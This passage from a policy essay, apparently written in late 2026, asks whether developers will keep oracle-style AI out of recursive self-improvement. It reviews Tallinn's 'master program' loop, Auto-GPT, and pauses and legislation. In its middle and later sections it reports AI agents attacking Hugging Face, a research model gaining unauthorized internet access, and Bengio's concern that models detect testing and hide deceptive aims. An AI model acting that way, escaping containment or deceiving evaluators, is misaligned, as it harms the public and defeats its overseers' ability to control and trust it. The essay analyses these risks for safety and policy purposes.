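The same method gives a rough date for an oracle that can do work that takes an expert a full working year. METR's trend implied about 22 months. Multiplying that by 1.6, AI's part of the speed-up on METR's main figures, gives about 35 months. This is close to the earlier estimate from the growth of software efficiency, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because the two calculations share some assumptions.

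The gap will widen if AI becomes more useful to researchers. With *f* at 5, a project that took other companies 18 months would take seven and a half years without AI. The gap would be wider because the other companies had become faster, and a team working without AI would still need about as long as before to build the same oracle.

### The least certain stage

Companies already know how to collect data, pretrain a model and release it with fixed weights. Models given a long time to answer have produced important new mathematics. Distillation has worked very well in chess, though nobody has shown that it can compress months of expert reasoning about medicine into a few seconds.

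Training on checked answers is the least certain stage for a general oracle, because subjects such as public health offer no quick way to check an answer. Even a ministry that waits for the results of one malaria plan can't see what would have happened under another. The later stages depend on this training. If the model doesn't learn to reason well about such questions, extra time won't help it much, and distillation will speed up its poor answers without improving them.

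Scientist AI might help here, because its training method checks whether probabilities agree with the evidence and with one another, so it doesn't need a verified answer to every question. For an oracle, this could be more valuable than the safety theorem. Researchers could test it by training a Predictor only on medical records and papers from before 2015, then asking it which treatments succeeded in later trials. If the Predictor did clearly better than an ordinary language model trained on the same material, that would be good evidence that an oracle can learn to reason about subjects where nobody can check the answers quickly.

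## Would developers keep an oracle out of its own development?

Even if the six-stage path could lead to an oracle, developers might not stay on it. Their system could probably suggest improvements to itself, and they would have to leave those suggestions unused. In 2011 Jaan Tallinn doubted that such restraint would last.

### The master program

His reason, in the emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn, was that anyone could connect such an oracle to a trivial "master program" with a measurable goal. The master program asks the oracle what to do, does it, and asks again. In Tallinn's example, it keeps asking which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The two programs together are an agent, even though the oracle still only answers questions.

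A master program can also ask about the oracle itself, which restarts the loop of self-improvement. In outline, it needs only three lines:

```
repeat:
    change = oracle("Which change to your code would most improve your predictions?")
    apply(change)
```

Tallinn thought this might happen through a bug as well as on purpose. That was plausible for the oracle he and Karnofsky had in mind, where `apply` would only have to edit a file. For a language model, `apply` would require experiments and a training run on thousands of chips. So although a hobbyist can turn a released model into an agent in an afternoon, they can't restart the loop at the frontier. Only a company with enough chips can do that, and it would have to do it on purpose.

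Tallinn also suggested that if an oracle's developers weren't worried about safety, having it improve its own code would be by far their easiest next gain. Groups with competing oracles would be under great pressure to make theirs predict better and spend less time waiting for a person.

Karnofsky replied that an owner would want "superweapons, medical advances, etc." as soon as possible, and would first see whether the oracle could supply them without being modified. Even if the oracle could usefully reprogram itself, he said, he might be afraid to let it. He expected the first owner to have at least a week's lead, and thought that would be enough to build an insurmountable advantage without the oracle rewriting itself. If he did let it modify itself, he would stop as soon as it produced a good enough plan.

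He also thought people put software in control of something only when they were very confident it was safe. He wrote that hooking up Google Maps to drive a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

### What people did with chat models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, a developer published Auto-GPT, a free program that prompted GPT-4 for the next step towards a user's goal, carried out that step with tools such as web search, and then prompted it again. Auto-GPT was almost exactly Tallinn's master program. In April, an anonymous user gave a version of it the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter.

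Nobody was harmed, because the model was far too weak for the task. But people had not waited until they were confident it was safe. AI companies then began training their models to work as agents, largely for the commercial reasons Gwern had given. Tallinn was clearly right about this half of his argument.

The evidence on self-improvement is more mixed. Companies sold answers about medicine, law and programming for several years before AI did much AI research, which is roughly the order Karnofsky expected. But this was probably mainly because the models weren't yet good enough at research. Once they were, companies quickly started using them for it. OpenAI reports that its agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents were working three times as many hours as the researchers. The median researcher's daily use of AI then roughly quadrupled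 by November.

Karnofsky's argument also depended on one owner having a decisive lead. But several companies have had similar models, often within months of one another, so each has had the incentive Tallinn described.

Karnofsky was closer to right in expecting developers to weigh an AI's suggestions themselves. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

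### What the companies plan

OpenAI doesn't intend to keep this arrangement. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's automated AI researcher, due by March 2028, would be able to set its own research questions. OpenAI says people would still supervise the system, and that it could also work on safety, strengthen defences against dangerous AI and make advanced AI cheaper. But the company acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, and that its reasons for automating research don't make rapid self-improvement desirable.

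Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has become more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was becoming more able to build the next generation. He thought companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all. Yet Anthropic still uses AI to help with its research.

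In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Yoshua Bengio asked AI companies not to "use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation". He argued that current models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model that seems honest may be deceptive. If it then designs its successor, any hidden aim could influence the new model, and the developers would have no reliable test to catch it. He wants companies to meet a very high standard of evidence before they take that risk.

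This is a good reason not to let a model run the research unsupervised, but a weaker reason not to ask it for one idea that researchers can understand and test themselves. It still applies to oracles as well as agents, because an oracle that had learned to please its grader could give bad advice about training without taking any actions itself. Researchers' review also becomes less effective as the model's suggestions become more numerous and harder to follow.

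OpenAI's hope that AI will help with safety research has a similar weakness. If developers can't tell whether a model is honest, they can fully rely on its research into honesty only where they can check the results independently.

Even Bengio told Wiblin that he was extending Scientist AI from a pure oracle into an agent, because the world was demanding agents. The agent would ask the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on the answers. This is a master program with a safety condition. It may be much safer than current agents, but Bengio's decision to build it supports Tallinn's view that oracles tend not to stay oracles.

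### What could hold a developer back

Most restraints that companies and governments had adopted or proposed by early December 2026 concern testing, security or release. A company can obey a rule about release and still use an unreleased model to design the next one.

| Measure | Status | Would it restrict AI's part in AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Announced 18 August 2026, lasted two weeks, over | No, it stopped one kind of training |
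| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October 2026, over | Only by interrupting the training of new models |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | No known limit |
| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Introduced, not law | No, it would license releases |
| SAFE AI Act (US House) | Discussion draft, not law | Indirectly, through limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14-day trial, announced 30 November 2026 | Yes, for 14 days |
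| SB 27 (California) | Introduced 7 December 2026, not law | Yes |

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it improved security and monitoring, but continued other research. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. That pause began after a research model gained limited internet access, and it covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. OpenAI paused both times because containment had failed, and neither pause was meant to keep AI out of research.

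A narrow restriction may also do little to slow a company, as OpenAI's data from August illustrate. When new security rules limited work on its Astra models, the computing power those models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by about 2%.

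The White House accord led to more outside scrutiny. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. According to Reuters, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could cover AI-run research, but nothing announced so far would limit it. Auditors could still be useful later, because enforcing such a limit would require seeing what happens inside the companies.

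Three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The draft that followed would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could prevent a rapid takeoff, but a company could still let AI do all its research as long as capabilities grew slowly enough.

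Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in December 2026, those measures would begin in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Congress is unlikely to move that fast, and any bill it hasn't passed lapses when the next Congress begins on 3 January.

### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day wait and also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks.

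A waiting period has little effect while new models take months to build, but a much larger one if AI speeds up the process. With a 90-day wait, at most about four successive models a year could each help to build the next, however quickly the AI worked. A 14-day wait would allow 26. Using a fixed assistant, as on the six-stage path, amounts to a waiting period that never ends.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff. Delaying pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are medians with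 wide uncertainty, but they suggest that restricting what new models may work on matters more than postponing a single training run.

California's SB 27 would require a waiting period from 1 April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that large developers could test a new model, sell access to it and use it for safety work during the wait. They could not use it to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve how they design or train frontier models. The restriction on using its output matters for an oracle because it would cover a developer who only asks for advice. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that goes to frontier research, including research done by AI agents. It doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait.

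Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they point out a serious loophole. The bill exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, about half of GPT-4's estimated total. If software efficiency has tripled every year since 2022, a model just under that limit could now match one that would have taken about 40 times GPT-4's training compute in 2022. A company could use such a model for research without waiting. Startups could also do the research with a large developer's newest model and pass on the results.

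Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He wouldn't have supported such a bill a year earlier. Congress could still override SB 27. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Restraint by one developer

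The case for restraint is that safety research needs time. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn this from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

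The case against giving up AI help alone is that a competitor may keep using it. Suppose a company with a three-month lead gave up AI help while an equally fast rival kept it. On METR's main figures for Anthropic, the rival would progress at 1.9 times the old pace and the company at about 1.2 times. The lead is worth 3 × 1.9 = 5.7 months of progress at the old pace, and the rival would close the gap by about 0.7 months each month, so it would catch up in roughly eight months. Published ideas would help the slower company keep up, but if AI became more useful, the rival would catch up sooner.

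Bengio compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by using AI, whatever the others do, yet they might all be better off if none did. Amodei answers that a leading company can set an example. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that a safety practice made them choose Anthropic, those companies take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

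A developer who only wants an oracle has less reason to care about losing the lead. A health ministry could still use the oracle's answers about malaria even if a rival company had a stronger agent. But the developer would need funding for a product that customers might not choose, and its restraint would not prevent a takeoff at the rival. Preventing one there would require rules that apply to every developer. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, and said the leading labs would need to take part.

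People who favour slowing down disagree about whether the United States can do so without China. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than that lead, so he thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. An oracle built without AI help might need much less time, since doing without that help was estimated to add roughly a year to an 18-month project. A country with a lead of more than a year could accept that delay and stay ahead, but only if all its developers accepted it too.
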